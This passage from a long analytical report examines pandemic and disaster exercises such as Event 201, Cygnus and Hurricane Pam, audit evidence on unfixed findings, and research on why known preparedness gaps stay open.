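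The WHO's Exercise Polaris II, held over two days in April 2026, was much closer to a test. According to NDTV's *WHO Simulates Global Outbreak Response To Boost Readiness For The Next Pandemic*, 26 countries activated their real emergency structures to respond to a fictional bacterium. Each country could then see whether its staff had shared information in time, and it had the authority to change its procedures if they hadn't.

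An exercise designed to persuade is also poor evidence for its own conclusions. Three days before Event 201, the hosts announced that the players' discussions and "the host's recommendations" would illustrate the policies the world needed. Freethink reports that the centre presented its proposals at the end of the exercise and that the players generally supported them. So the hosts probably held most of these views beforehand and built a scenario that made them vivid. This is a legitimate way to teach, and the views were mostly sensible, but the exercise was unlikely to show that any of them were wrong.

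The hosts could not assign work to anyone outside their own organisations. But they did have some power, because the recommendation on finance was addressed partly to foundations, and one of the hosts, the Gates Foundation, is among the richest in the world. On 5 February 2020 it promised up to $100 million for the response to the new virus.

### Whether anyone ignored a warning

Nobody had a duty to reply to Event 201's recommendations, so anyone who says that leaders ignored them has to explain which leaders, and what they should have done by when. The recommendations also came too late. The virus had emerged in December, and within a week of their publication it had infected hundreds of people and reached five countries, according to Global Health NOW's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020). The hosts' text does not mention the outbreak, and it cites a source they had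 last consulted on 5 December. The WHO declared a pandemic less than eight weeks after publication, which left enough time to draft better public messages but not to negotiate an international stockpile.

Defenders of the "ignored warning" view can answer that the document's date matters little. The hosts had invited influential people, shown the scenario online and presented their main ideas in October. Their purpose was to persuade leaders who could act, so it is reasonable to ask whether they did. The message was not new either. The same centre had run such exercises since Dark Winter in 2001, and in January 2019 it repeated Clade X with three members of Congress and two senior administration officials among the players, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019).

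*At the End of Every Pandemic*, a paper on planning for the next pandemic, takes this side and claims that policymakers "largely ignored" the improvements that pandemic games had suggested. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks (GCR), is more cautious. It lists whether anyone followed up the results of pandemic exercises, and why, among its open questions.

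Event 201's defenders have a convincing answer about the 18 years before the exercise, but a much less convincing one about the last ten weeks of 2019. In *Amesh Adalja*, Adalja gave the example of researchers in Texas who developed a vaccine against SARS but got only as far as animal trials because the money ran out. He thinks the world should have been working on coronavirus vaccines since at least 2003. Governments and foundations could have paid for this at any point, and they didn't need another exercise to know that.

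When an exercise meant to persuade people fails to do so, its organisers are partly responsible. Freethink observed that everyone at the Pierre hotel had some connection to infectious disease. Halton, who said she had spent a significant part of recent years worrying about a pandemic, did not need convincing. A sceptical finance minister would have been a more useful guest, but much harder to get for a whole morning. Chikwe Ihekweazu, who ran Nigeria's disease control agency, told Freethink that companies help readily during an outbreak but are difficult to interest afterwards. Toner had also seen policymakers and business leaders gain and lose interest, and a one-morning exercise was unlikely to change that.

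### Prediction and conspiracy theories

On 23 January 2020, Business Insider published *Health experts issued an ominous warning about a coronavirus pandemic* (2020), with a headline saying that a simulation had shown a coronavirus "could kill 65 million people". The next day the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the scenario was not a prediction, that the centre was not now forecasting 65 million deaths, and that the inputs to its model were "not similar" to the new virus.

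Nobody yet knew the real virus well enough to be sure of the last point. It proved right about the death rate, since Covid-19 killed far fewer than 7 per cent of the people it infected. In other ways the two viruses were much alike, because people with mild symptoms spread both and air travel carried both abroad. But the choice of a coronavirus was unsurprising, since coronaviruses had already caused SARS and MERS and scientists knew that bats carried many more, as Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) explains.

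Many people nevertheless took the exercise as proof of a plot. The rapper Pitbull called it a rehearsal for the pandemic in September 2020, and Settles (2022), in *Recycled claim is still false*, checked the clip when it circulated again two years later. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became secretary of HHS in 2025, claimed that the exercise showed officials already knew about Covid-19. A Pew survey cited in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2020) found that 71 per cent of American adults had heard the claim that powerful people planned the outbreak. A third of those, or nearly a quarter of all adults, thought it definitely or probably true, though the question was not specifically about Event 201.

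The hosts announced the exercise in August 2019 and invited the press, which makes a secret plot unlikely. Their openness did not prevent the accusations, and it gave accusers plenty of video to cut up. In December 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) had to explain that another of its scenarios, written between 2015 and 2017, was not a prediction either. PolitiFact has found the same accusation made about an exercise held in October 2022.

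It is hard to say how much harm this has done. It takes up staff time and may make some people distrust the centre's advice in the next outbreak. It also gives organisers a reason to choose less realistic scenarios or to keep realistic ones private, as British officials did with Exercise Alice. Tara Kirk Sell, who helped write the Event 201 script, told the news agency AFP, in remarks carried by BOOM, that foreseeing so many of the problems "just means that we're good at our jobs". The centre's web page on the exercise now opens with a notice that the scenario and the model's inputs were fictional.

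## Audits and reviews of many exercises

Hurricane Pam, Exercise Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and Event 201 became famous because disasters followed them, so they cannot show what usually happens to exercise findings. A better sample would include exercises that hardly anyone remembers. The closest to such a sample is *Biodefense* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. It provides good evidence of which kinds of problem recur, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone fixed them.

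### Seventy-four exercises

GAO found 74 biological exercises from 2009 to 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. They ranged from a 2013 tabletop exercise with two federal agencies and one state to the Crimson Contagion functional exercise.

GAO could get an after-action report or similar record for only 42 of the 74 exercises. Sometimes the agency had never written a report or could not find one, and sometimes it did not know who had the authority to release it. Records were scarcest for exercises on natural human diseases other than influenza, the group that includes Covid-19, where GAO got them for only four of 13. An agency that cannot find the record of an exercise is unlikely to be working through the findings, so some findings were probably lost before anyone was made responsible for them.

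GAO then read 19 after-action reports closely, 11 on exercises and eight on the real responses to H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika. The reports contained 507 findings, 225 of which concerned more than one federal department. Of those 225, 70 described strengths and 155 described things to improve: 54 on coordinating the response and its supplies, 52 on sharing information, 22 on plans and exercises, and 27 on everything else. The same kinds of problems recurred early in the Covid-19 response, when officials from all ten states that GAO interviewed described problems with information and officials from eight described problems with coordination.

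GAO's categories are too broad to show that the same gaps stayed open for ten years. Its examples of poor coordination include a difficulty between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the State Department over the safety of Ebola responders in 2014, and the confusion in Crimson Contagion about who was in charge. Solving one problem would not have helped with the other. Every large emergency strains coordination, so auditors would find some trouble of this kind even in a country that fixed whatever its exercises exposed. GAO also favoured exercises with many federal agencies, and it warned that its sample does not represent all after-action reports.

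Narrower findings make a stronger case. Thornton and colleagues summarise pandemic exercises held in several places, and some of the findings are strikingly alike. In a 2006 tabletop exercise, officials in Dallas County, Texas, ran short of protective equipment, had nowhere to store the dead and lacked a rule for when to close schools. The organisers of Winter Willow, a British exercise with more than 5,000 participants the following year, wanted more work on the demand for masks, guidance for handling more deaths, and the practicalities of closing schools. Masks and the storage of bodies came up again in Scotland's Silver Swan exercises in 2015, and both came up alongside school closures in Cygnus in 2016.

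For nine years, British officials kept recording problems in the same three areas. The problems remained unsolved, but officials may still have been working on them. A health department could have written a decent plan for excess deaths in 2008, for example, and later found in a harsher scenario that it needed a better one.

An exercise's findings also depend on what it tests. Organisers named the capabilities they were testing in 28 of the 42 exercises with records. They listed supply chain security in none of the 28, and logistics in only four individual exercises and one series. Officials from five states told GAO that exercises had seldom tested large-scale logistics or other problems they faced in 2020. Agencies may have received so many findings about coordination partly because they repeatedly rehearsed it.

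GAO did not check what happened to the individual findings, and it acknowledged that agencies might have dealt with some of them. Officials from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009 because organisers tend to work on problems from one exercise in the next. But they and officials from the other departments also told GAO that there was no mechanism to ensure agencies carried out corrective actions involving more than one department.

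GAO wanted a group of officials from several departments to compare the results of exercises and real emergencies, look for common causes, and name the agencies responsible for addressing them. It made this and three other recommendations to each of four departments, 16 in all. The government replaced its biodefense strategy in 2022, abolished the group that was to do the work, and did not transfer its duties. GAO then closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid". It had made a similar recommendation in February 2009 about outbreaks of diseases that animals pass to people, and eventually closed that one as not implemented.

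### A legal duty to keep track

Congress had tried to prevent this after Katrina by passing the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which tells FEMA to set up a "remedial action management program". The clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Remedial action management program*, requires FEMA to analyse exercises and real events, send after-action reports to participants, and "conduct remedial action tracking and long-term trend analysis". Another section of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Training and exercises*, requires a national exercise at least every two years. In 2007 Congress amended that section to call for prompt after-action reports and for plans to incorporate the lessons quickly.

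These clauses require FEMA to record and track corrective actions, but they do not require other departments to carry out those actions, and they give FEMA no power to compel them. FEMA could therefore have complied fully even if every gap remained open.

FEMA also did not fully comply with these requirements. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) found that nobody had set up a process for tracking weaknesses since the first TOPOFF terrorism exercise in 2000. FEMA had started a corrective action programme in 2007 but had not fully implemented it. Also in 2009, GAO recommended that FEMA obtain the information from past exercises that it needed for the tracking the Act required, and GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented.

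In *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010), the inspector general's office looked more closely at TOPOFF 4, an exercise that simulated an attack with a radioactive bomb. TOPOFF 4 produced 54 corrective actions, and FEMA included ten of them in the next national exercise, in 2009. The 2009 exercise was about keeping terrorists out of the country and had no response or recovery phase, so planners left out the 43 actions on radiation, response and recovery, along with one they considered out of scope. Several of the ten they kept were modest, such as reviewing meeting schedules and considering web conferences.

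There are good reasons not to rehearse the response to a radioactive bomb every year, and other agencies did plan or run exercises on radiation and long-term recovery. The more serious problem was that FEMA recorded the corrective actions in a database but depended on each department to carry them out and report progress. Some departments had not named anyone to do this, and in others the person had left and not been replaced. The inspector general proposed federal regulations on reporting. FEMA offered instead to work out an arrangement with the White House, and the inspector general accepted.

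The office returned to the subject in *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012). It found that FEMA had no clear guidance on tracking even the corrective actions assigned to FEMA itself, and no order of priority for completing them. It recommended that FEMA confirm each completed action in a later exercise or a real event before sharing it as a lesson learned. FEMA's remedial action programme used the term more loosely and did not require this confirmation. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2011), the programme defined a "lesson learned" as a course of action that had gone very well or very badly and that other staff should hear about.

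In May 2020, 14 years after the Act, GAO found that FEMA still lacked a formal mechanism for documenting and tracking lessons and corrective actions, according to an account of a Congressional Research Service report by Legis1, a site that covers Congress. FEMA's parent department agreed and set up a system that ranks problems and gives them completion dates. GAO had closed its 2009 recommendation as implemented, so FEMA's earlier arrangements were either too narrow or had lapsed. Either way, closing the recommendation did not guarantee that FEMA would have a working system ten years later.

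Tracking lessons and corrective actions is feasible for one organisation with a clear chain of command. In 2009 GAO audited Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for defending the United States, and found that it had a systematic programme for this, with some gaps. FEMA was trying to do the same for departments that did not take its orders.

### What researchers measure

Researchers have also reviewed many exercises at once, but they have mostly asked different questions. Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research on health exercises in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* and found that studies mainly reported what participants had learned and how confident they felt. The same group later questioned health workers who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, and found that those who had taken part in exercises felt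 better prepared. This connects exercises with a real emergency, but it relies on people's own judgement of their readiness, so it cannot show whether a hospital had closed a particular gap.

Exercise organisers rely on similar measures. The exercises that Thornton and colleagues describe usually ended with a "hot wash", a discussion among the participants immediately afterwards, sometimes followed by a questionnaire. Between 70 and 90 per cent of those who answered about Cygnus agreed that it had achieved its aim. Ninety per cent of respondents thought Silver Swan had mainly or completely met its objectives. Participants in Cygnus could be pleased with the exercise and still conclude that the country's plans were inadequate, since the aim was to assess those plans. Their satisfaction is some evidence of how well the organisers ran the three-day exercise, but it doesn't show whether anyone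 acted on the findings over the next three years.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, commissioned the review *Public Health Emergency Operations Coordination* (Patel, 2019). Patel analysed 35 after-action reports and 29 case reports on when health departments should open an emergency operations centre and what makes one work. Of these 64 reports, 48 concerned real events and 16 concerned functional or full-scale exercises. Patel gave tabletop exercises low priority, reasoning that they involve neither real experience nor simulation, and in the end analysed none.

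That was a sensible choice for the question, but it means one of the larger reviews includes nothing from the most popular type of exercise.

Patel does include one lesson that can be followed over time. In 1999 Nassau County, New York, decided not to open its operations centre for West Nile virus, which was then new to the area. When the virus returned in 2008, the county opened the centre, and Patel lists this among the cases in which an earlier decision influenced a later one. But the lesson came from a real outbreak, not an exercise. None of these reviews took a set of problems found in exercises, checked which had been fixed, and compared the fixed and unfixed ones in an emergency.

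### Where the data are missing

Such a study would have to include both fixed and unfixed findings and, for each, cases where a disaster that would test the finding followed and cases where none did.

| | A disaster followed | No disaster followed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fixed | Some evidence, mostly from agencies describing their own successes, such as the draft pandemic bill after Cygnus | Almost none in public; some entries in tracking databases |
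| Finding not fixed | Plenty, from inquiries, hearings and journalists, such as the buses after Pam | Almost none in public; some entries in tracking databases |

Almost everything known about unheeded warnings comes from exercises that were followed within a few years by the disaster they simulated. Most exercises are not, so the rest must have produced far more findings. FEMA's databases could help to identify those findings, but Legis1 notes that the government does not publish the results of its national exercises.

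Another reason the top left box contains so little is that investigators have little to examine when a fix works. If New Orleans had hired enough bus drivers in 2004, the senators would have spent their hearing on something else, and their report might have mentioned the hiring only briefly in an appendix.

Investigations after disasters can greatly overstate how often agencies neglect what exercises reveal, as an invented example shows. Suppose agencies record 1,000 gaps during exercises, fix 600 and leave 400 open. Disasters then test 5 per cent of each group, or 30 fixed gaps and 20 open ones. Investigators are looking for what went wrong, so they notice all 20 open gaps but only three of the fixed ones. They would conclude that agencies had neglected 20 gaps out of 23, or 87 per cent, when the true share was 40 per cent.

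Public inquiries probably overstate how common neglect is, while agencies' own records probably understate it. For example, an agency's database may show 600 findings as fixed even though some of the fixes don't work.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry avoided part of this problem by counting all 22 lessons from Cygnus, including those that officials had finished implementing. That count is fair to the exercise, but people examined Cygnus only because a pandemic had come.

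### Fischhoff's experiments

The exercises people study are a selected sample, and hindsight affects how people interpret them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*.

Fischhoff gave students a short account of an event that few of them knew about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account described the strengths and weaknesses of both sides but not how the war ended. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one. Fischhoff did not tell one group the outcome. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of those groups received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

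| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, with settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome looked more likely to the students who believed it had happened, whether or not it had. They also gave more weight to the details in the account that fitted that outcome. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other students who did not know it would have. Their estimates were still too high. People do not notice how much knowing the outcome has changed their view, so asking an inquiry's members to ignore it is unlikely to be enough.

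The students were reading about a distant war and had nothing at stake, so the exact percentages may not hold for a public inquiry. But people who read the Cygnus report today are in a similar position. They know that thousands of care home residents died in 2020, so the passages on care homes stand out. An official in 2017 had 22 lessons to deal with. The 19 documents GAO studied contained almost 27 findings each on average, including strengths, with no indication of which would turn out to matter.

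Looking at many exercises together weakens, above all, the claim that they were prophetic. GAO reviewed 74 exercises and knew the scenarios of 71. Twenty-four involved a deliberate attack, 22 an influenza pandemic, 13 some other natural disease in people, and 12 a disease of animals or plants. A reader of that list in the summer of 2019 would have had as much reason to fear anthrax as a new virus from abroad. There were about two influenza exercises a year on average, so a pandemic beginning in almost any year would have come soon after a rehearsal for one. Crimson Contagion's resemblance to Covid-19 seems uncanny mainly because people have forgotten the other 21 influenza exercises.

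However, officials had recorded before the disasters that New Orleans lacked bus drivers and that nobody knew how many places British care homes had, so these findings are not products of hindsight. It is fair to ask why those gaps stayed open, but much less fair to say that officials should have known which of their many gaps a disaster would expose first.

A better test would be to give experienced emergency planners old after-action reports with all names and dates removed, including some that no disaster followed, and ask them to rank the findings by urgency. If they ranked the care home findings near the top, the case against the officials of 2017 would be much stronger.

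### How many findings stay unfixed

The only figure that covers several exercises comes from a 2012 press release by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized*. In it, Representative Bennie Thompson cited the inspector general's 2012 audit as showing that agencies had completed fewer than 40 per cent of the corrective actions from national exercises. The audit's one-page summary gives no percentage and concentrates on the actions assigned to FEMA, so the figure may cover only those actions.

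GAO (2023) reported that 21 of its 29 recommendations on biological incidents were still unimplemented in March 2023. These were not findings from an exercise, so the figure doesn't measure how often exercise warnings were neglected.

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40% completed by 2012 | Corrective actions from American national exercises | Second-hand, and unclear whose actions it covers |
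| 14 of 22 unfinished in June 2020 | Lessons from Cygnus | One exercise, examined because a pandemic followed |
| 10 of 54 carried into the next national exercise | Corrective actions from TOPOFF 4 | Counts what FEMA included in one later exercise, not what anyone fixed |
| 21 of 29 unimplemented in March 2023 | GAO's recommendations on biological incidents | Advice from auditors |

The first two rows show similar shares of unfinished work, at more than 60 per cent of the American actions and 64 per cent of the British lessons. The similarity may be a coincidence, and two figures from very large government exercises are weak evidence about a hospital that runs a tabletop exercise for its own staff and can change its rota the next morning. In both figures, a finding also counts as done when an agency says the work is complete. The share of findings that somebody fixed and then tested again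 must be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

The general rate of unfixed findings is unknown. For large national exercises involving many agencies, the limited evidence suggests that more than half of the findings may still be open several years later, but a little new data could change that estimate. GAO already had a list of 155 things to improve, drawn from 19 reports, and could have asked the agencies for the current status of each.

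## Studies of why known gaps stay open

Researchers explain governments' neglect of known dangers mainly by voters, short terms of office, errors of judgement, and the way organisations write and use reports. A government may also leave a gap open because the money is better spent elsewhere. Hardly any of this research tracks what happens to findings from exercises. Most of it deals with public spending, laboratory games and reports on real disasters, so applying it to Hurricane Pam or Exercise Cygnus takes some care.

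### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in almost all of America's 3,141 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up the relief and preparedness spending each county had received in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that counties that always flood or always vote Republican would not distort the result. They also controlled for each county's vote at the previous election, because presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them.

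When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the vote for the president's party rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1 per cent rise in this spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so spending another $6.7 million would have prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra then added the savings from later cycles, reduced by 4 per cent a year for interest and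 6 per cent for wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 for each dollar.

That figure is uncertain. The statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and the authors point out that a government that builds the most urgent defences first will get less from the next dollar. They applied the percentage saving to damage across the whole country, but only 35 per cent of their county records show any preparedness spending, and a 1 per cent increase prevents no damage where spending is zero. Still, preparedness would be a good investment even at $3.

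The paper's tests count against voter impatience as the reason preparedness spending wins no votes, since spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. The type of spending may be a better explanation. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness spending is for shared purposes.

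Election results also can't show what voters know. Someone may be glad of a levee and have no idea who paid for it. Later researchers have therefore studied what people want governments to spend money on, and whether living through a disaster changes their minds. Healy and Malhotra themselves found cases in which voters seemed to care about preparedness. In 2006, the year after Katrina, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood defences. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote did 1.9 per cent better in counties with these grants than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this.

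Such support may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. (Some of the drop must come from counting one answer instead of two.)

The county study is most relevant to exercise findings that were expensive to fix, such as a lack of mask factories or care-home places. It is less relevant to simple fixes like a new form for requesting ventilators, which voters would not have noticed and a government could have written without needing votes.

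### Four years and twenty

Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 7.8 per cent over a four-year term and 33 per cent over 20 years. Suppose also that a fix costs £50 million and would prevent £400 million of damage if the disaster happened.

| Years counted | Chance of the disaster | Expected damage avoided |
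|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | £16 million |
| 4 | 7.8% | £31 million |
| 20 | 33% | £133 million |

A minister who counted only the benefits during her own four years would weigh £31 million against the £50 million cost and refuse to fund the fix. If it took two years to build, she would count only £16 million. Refusing would be sensible for her but bad for almost everyone else, because the public would gain £133 million over all 20 years, or about £97 million if later savings are discounted at 3.5 per cent a year.

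If the same protection cost £1 million, even the most selfish minister would pay for it. Short terms in office can therefore help explain why governments don't build spare factories, but not why nobody in the British health department finished two inexpensive briefing papers after Exercise Alice.

Real ministers also look further ahead than this imaginary one. In February 2017 British ministers asked for plans for several kinds of pandemic, which would mostly have helped their successors. It is also unclear whether longer terms would make preparedness popular. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when the president could easily have claimed credit, and found that voters did not reward those either.

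A simpler problem is that people change jobs halfway through the work, as Sean Fontenot did in Louisiana and Jeremy Hunt did in Britain. Longer terms or a proper handover might have helped in both cases.

### Games about earthquakes and hurricanes

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people protect themselves well when they have every reason to. Meyer and Kunreuther (2005), in *An Experimental Analysis of Learning from Experience about Natural-Hazards*, gave players homes in a simulated community with occasional earthquakes. Players could buy several kinds of protection without knowing at first which worked, and could learn from their own losses and their neighbours'. They kept paying for measures that did nothing and spent too little on highly effective ones. They tended to copy their neighbours, who were also spending too little, and stopped experimenting too soon.

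Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, set out a simple model of how this can happen. Each year a resident decides whether to put up storm shutters, and the chance *P* that he does so follows the rule

P(this year) = α × P(last year) + (1 − α) × x(last year)

α measures the force of habit, and *x* measures how strongly last year's experience supported putting up shutters. *x* equals 1 if a storm came and *d* if not, where *d* is the strength of the loss that the resident can imagine. In Meyer's illustration, a storm comes one year in five, α is 0.6 and *d* is only 0.2. The resident puts up shutters in 36 per cent of years on average, although the model assumes that doing so would be worthwhile every year. From that average, a storm raises the chance to 62 per cent, and it then falls to 45, 35 and 29 per cent over three quiet years.

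Meyer then ran two hurricane experiments in which players could earn money by choosing well, and players behaved much as the model predicts. They spent more on protection after a loss and less after a period without one, even when their protection had prevented one. In the second experiment, home improvements lasted from season to season, so players ended up better protected, but only after losses they could have avoided, and they still spent less than the best amount.

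An exercise is in effect an attempt to raise *d* by making a disaster that has not happened feel real enough to act on. If imagined losses affect decisions as little as the players' behaviour suggests, the effect of an exercise should fade quickly. But Meyer did not test exercises, and a manager who has spent a three-day exercise running out of hospital beds may imagine a pandemic more vividly than a student imagines a storm.

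Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. New flood insurance policies in the United States rose by 53 per cent in the year after Katrina, then fell back to their earlier level by 2008. People may have forgotten the danger, or they may have bought too much insurance out of fear and later corrected the mistake. Meyer raises this objection himself, and it is why he used games in which he could calculate the best choice. Royal (2016), in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, found that players were rational in some ways and irrational in others. They took more risks when they faced the same small danger repeatedly than when they chose once, which is slightly worrying because budget officials face the same small danger every year.

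Meyer and Kunreuther have since sorted such mistakes into six biases: myopia (looking only a short way ahead), amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding. Wharton's *Role of Heuristics Primer* (2020) applies these to organisations as well as individuals. The list is useful for checking a decision before making it, but it is too flexible to explain one afterwards, because almost any decision that turned out badly can be attributed to at least one of the six.

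The players were also individuals with no minutes, files or colleagues. Organisations write after-action reports partly to avoid relying on memory, and the British ministers who met in February 2017 had not forgotten about pandemics. Errors of judgement may explain why nobody paid for a reserve of care-home places, but they don't explain well why a board with a list of tasks stopped meeting.

### Fantasy documents

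In his 1999 sociology book *Mission Improbable*, Clarke argues that known gaps can stay open even when nobody has forgotten them. Some organisations have to plan for disasters they have never experienced and probably couldn't control, such as a ten-million-gallon oil spill at sea. They produce what he calls "fantasy documents", plans used mainly to persuade others that experts are in charge. His examples include a plan for evacuating crowded Long Island after a nuclear accident.

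Organisations base these plans on what they already know. Electricity companies deal with storms all the time, so they modelled their nuclear accident plans on their storm plans, which made a danger that nobody understood look like an ordinary, acceptable risk. Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book, retells the story of the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. The plan covered the chain of command and the available vehicles, but members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters. An organisation can produce such a plan without anyone lying, in response to pressure from regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups.

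Guillén liked the book but complained that Clarke could not decide whether fantasy documents do harm or have no effect. Guillén suspected that they do harm, because people who believe in a plan become less watchful. The draft plan from Hurricane Pam somewhat supports this, since its assumption about buses made the transport problem look settled. But the planners openly called it unfinished, which people don't do when they are trying to reassure an audience.

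Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, applied the idea to reports written after disasters. He argued that officials often produce them to prove that somebody has "done something", and that people generally ignore them once they are out. In a summary for The Society Pages, he describes five common patterns:

- The government changes policy at once and hardly investigates.
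- It investigates badly, and the report states the obvious or protects officials.
- It changes policy in ways that have little to do with what investigators recommended.
- It investigates well and then changes nothing.
- It investigates well and acts on the results.

Only the last counts as full learning. His example is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely. His example of the second pattern is the White House report on Katrina. That classification is a bit harsh, since the report admitted that federal plans had failed, though few people would have believed a denial by then.

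Birkland's theory is hard to test. He acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether anyone has learned from a disaster, which makes it just as difficult to show that a particular report was a fantasy. Years later, a good report whose recommendations nobody funded can look much the same as one that was never meant seriously.

Exercise reports also differ from the reports he studied. The Cygnus report was frank and confidential, so it could not reassure the public. The government's later claim to Parliament that it had acted on every recommendation fits the theory much better. Anyone looking for fantasy documents after an exercise should therefore probably focus less on the report and more on official claims about progress.

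### Eleven incident managers

In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) asked why American emergency services keep recording the same lessons. They read reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, then spent a day with eleven senior managers who had dealt with the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 2001 attacks, Katrina and other emergencies. The reports and the managers described the same recurring problems with command, communications, planning, resource supply and dealings with the public.

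The managers said lessons get lost at almost every stage. Each agency tends to write its own report, and the versions can differ so much that "sometimes you wonder if people were on the same incident". Agencies fear blame, so they take out details, leaving the text too vague to act on. By the time a report appears, leaders have often left or moved on to another problem.

Writing the report can even make things worse, because people feel that they have already learned. One manager admitted that his colleagues spent a lot of time on reports but never turned the lessons into training. Staff who have barely practised a new procedure go back to the old one under stress, and nobody notices the problem until the next emergency. A chief from Oklahoma City said that after the bombing his department thought it was ready for another major incident, and then had "the same problems all over again".

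The managers said evaluators often had a correct answer in mind, kept it to themselves and criticised players who didn't find it, so people stayed away or hid their mistakes. They also said an exercise held once a year reaches only the staff on duty that day. In their view, "more exercises is not the answer", and they wanted fewer exercises with narrower aims.

They gave one example of a lesson that spread fast. Within 18 months of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, police tactical teams across the country had changed how they respond to a gunman. Parents everywhere were frightened, the local police admitted they had handled the shooting wrongly, and an existing police network carried the new procedure to every department. It surely also helped that a police department can change its own tactics without asking anyone. Firefighters took five years, and suffered many deaths, before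 they set up rapid intervention teams, even though many in the service knew the teams were needed.

Companies drift in a similar way, according to *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (CU Denver, 2016), which describes research based partly on NASA's two shuttle disasters. After a crisis, a firm concentrates on safety, then gradually moves attention and money back to efficiency and new products until the next crisis.

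Eleven managers are a very small sample, and people who run emergency services are likely to blame politicians and budgets. Donahue and Tuohy read the reports informally and left out those on exercises. They also concede that large disasters are inherently hard to manage, which explains some of the repetition, as it does in GAO's review. But the account of how lessons get lost is convincing because it matches the vague wording, missing deadlines and unassigned tasks in the records of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion.

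### When leaving a gap open is reasonable

Leaving a known gap open can be the right choice, although the explanations so far have all treated it as a failure. In the worked example, spending £50 million on the fix prevents about £97 million of damage to the public. If the health service could prevent £150 million of harm by spending the same money on ambulances, it should do that and leave the gap open, even though the fix is worth more than it costs.

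The calculation also depends on the yearly chance of the disaster, which nobody knows well. If it is 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the chance over 20 years is about 9.5 per cent, and the £50 million fix prevents only about £38 million of damage on average. Sensible officials could easily disagree about whether a severe pandemic comes once in 50 years or once in 200.

Training time is also scarce. Donahue and Tuohy's managers pointed out that fire and police departments can't take people off duty to train for everything. A fire chief was angry that the federal government made him prepare for terrorism when he wanted to prepare for "the things I know I'll face". He was making a rational case for neglecting one rare danger, but he was also describing a government that had chosen its priorities badly. Birkland makes the same complaint about federal policy after the September 2001 attacks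 in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009).

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an official who declines to fix a gap is being reasonable or biased. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, observes that people find it hard to stay prepared for unlikely events, especially when this takes scarce time and money. Letting preparations lapse might be short-sighted or sensible. The best way to tell is to check whether anyone compared the fix with other uses of the money. An official who has done so can say what the fix would cost, what the money will be spent on instead, and when the decision will be reviewed.

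By that standard, the four exercises offer little evidence of reasoned refusal. The closest example is the British decision to pause pandemic planning to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Officials at least reported the pause to their minister, but nobody seems to have compared the two risks. FEMA said it had no money for Pam, which is a reason for delay but not a comparison with other needs. Scarcity hardly applies to the gaps that needed the least to fix, such as HHS's missing request form.

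### The explanations and the four exercises

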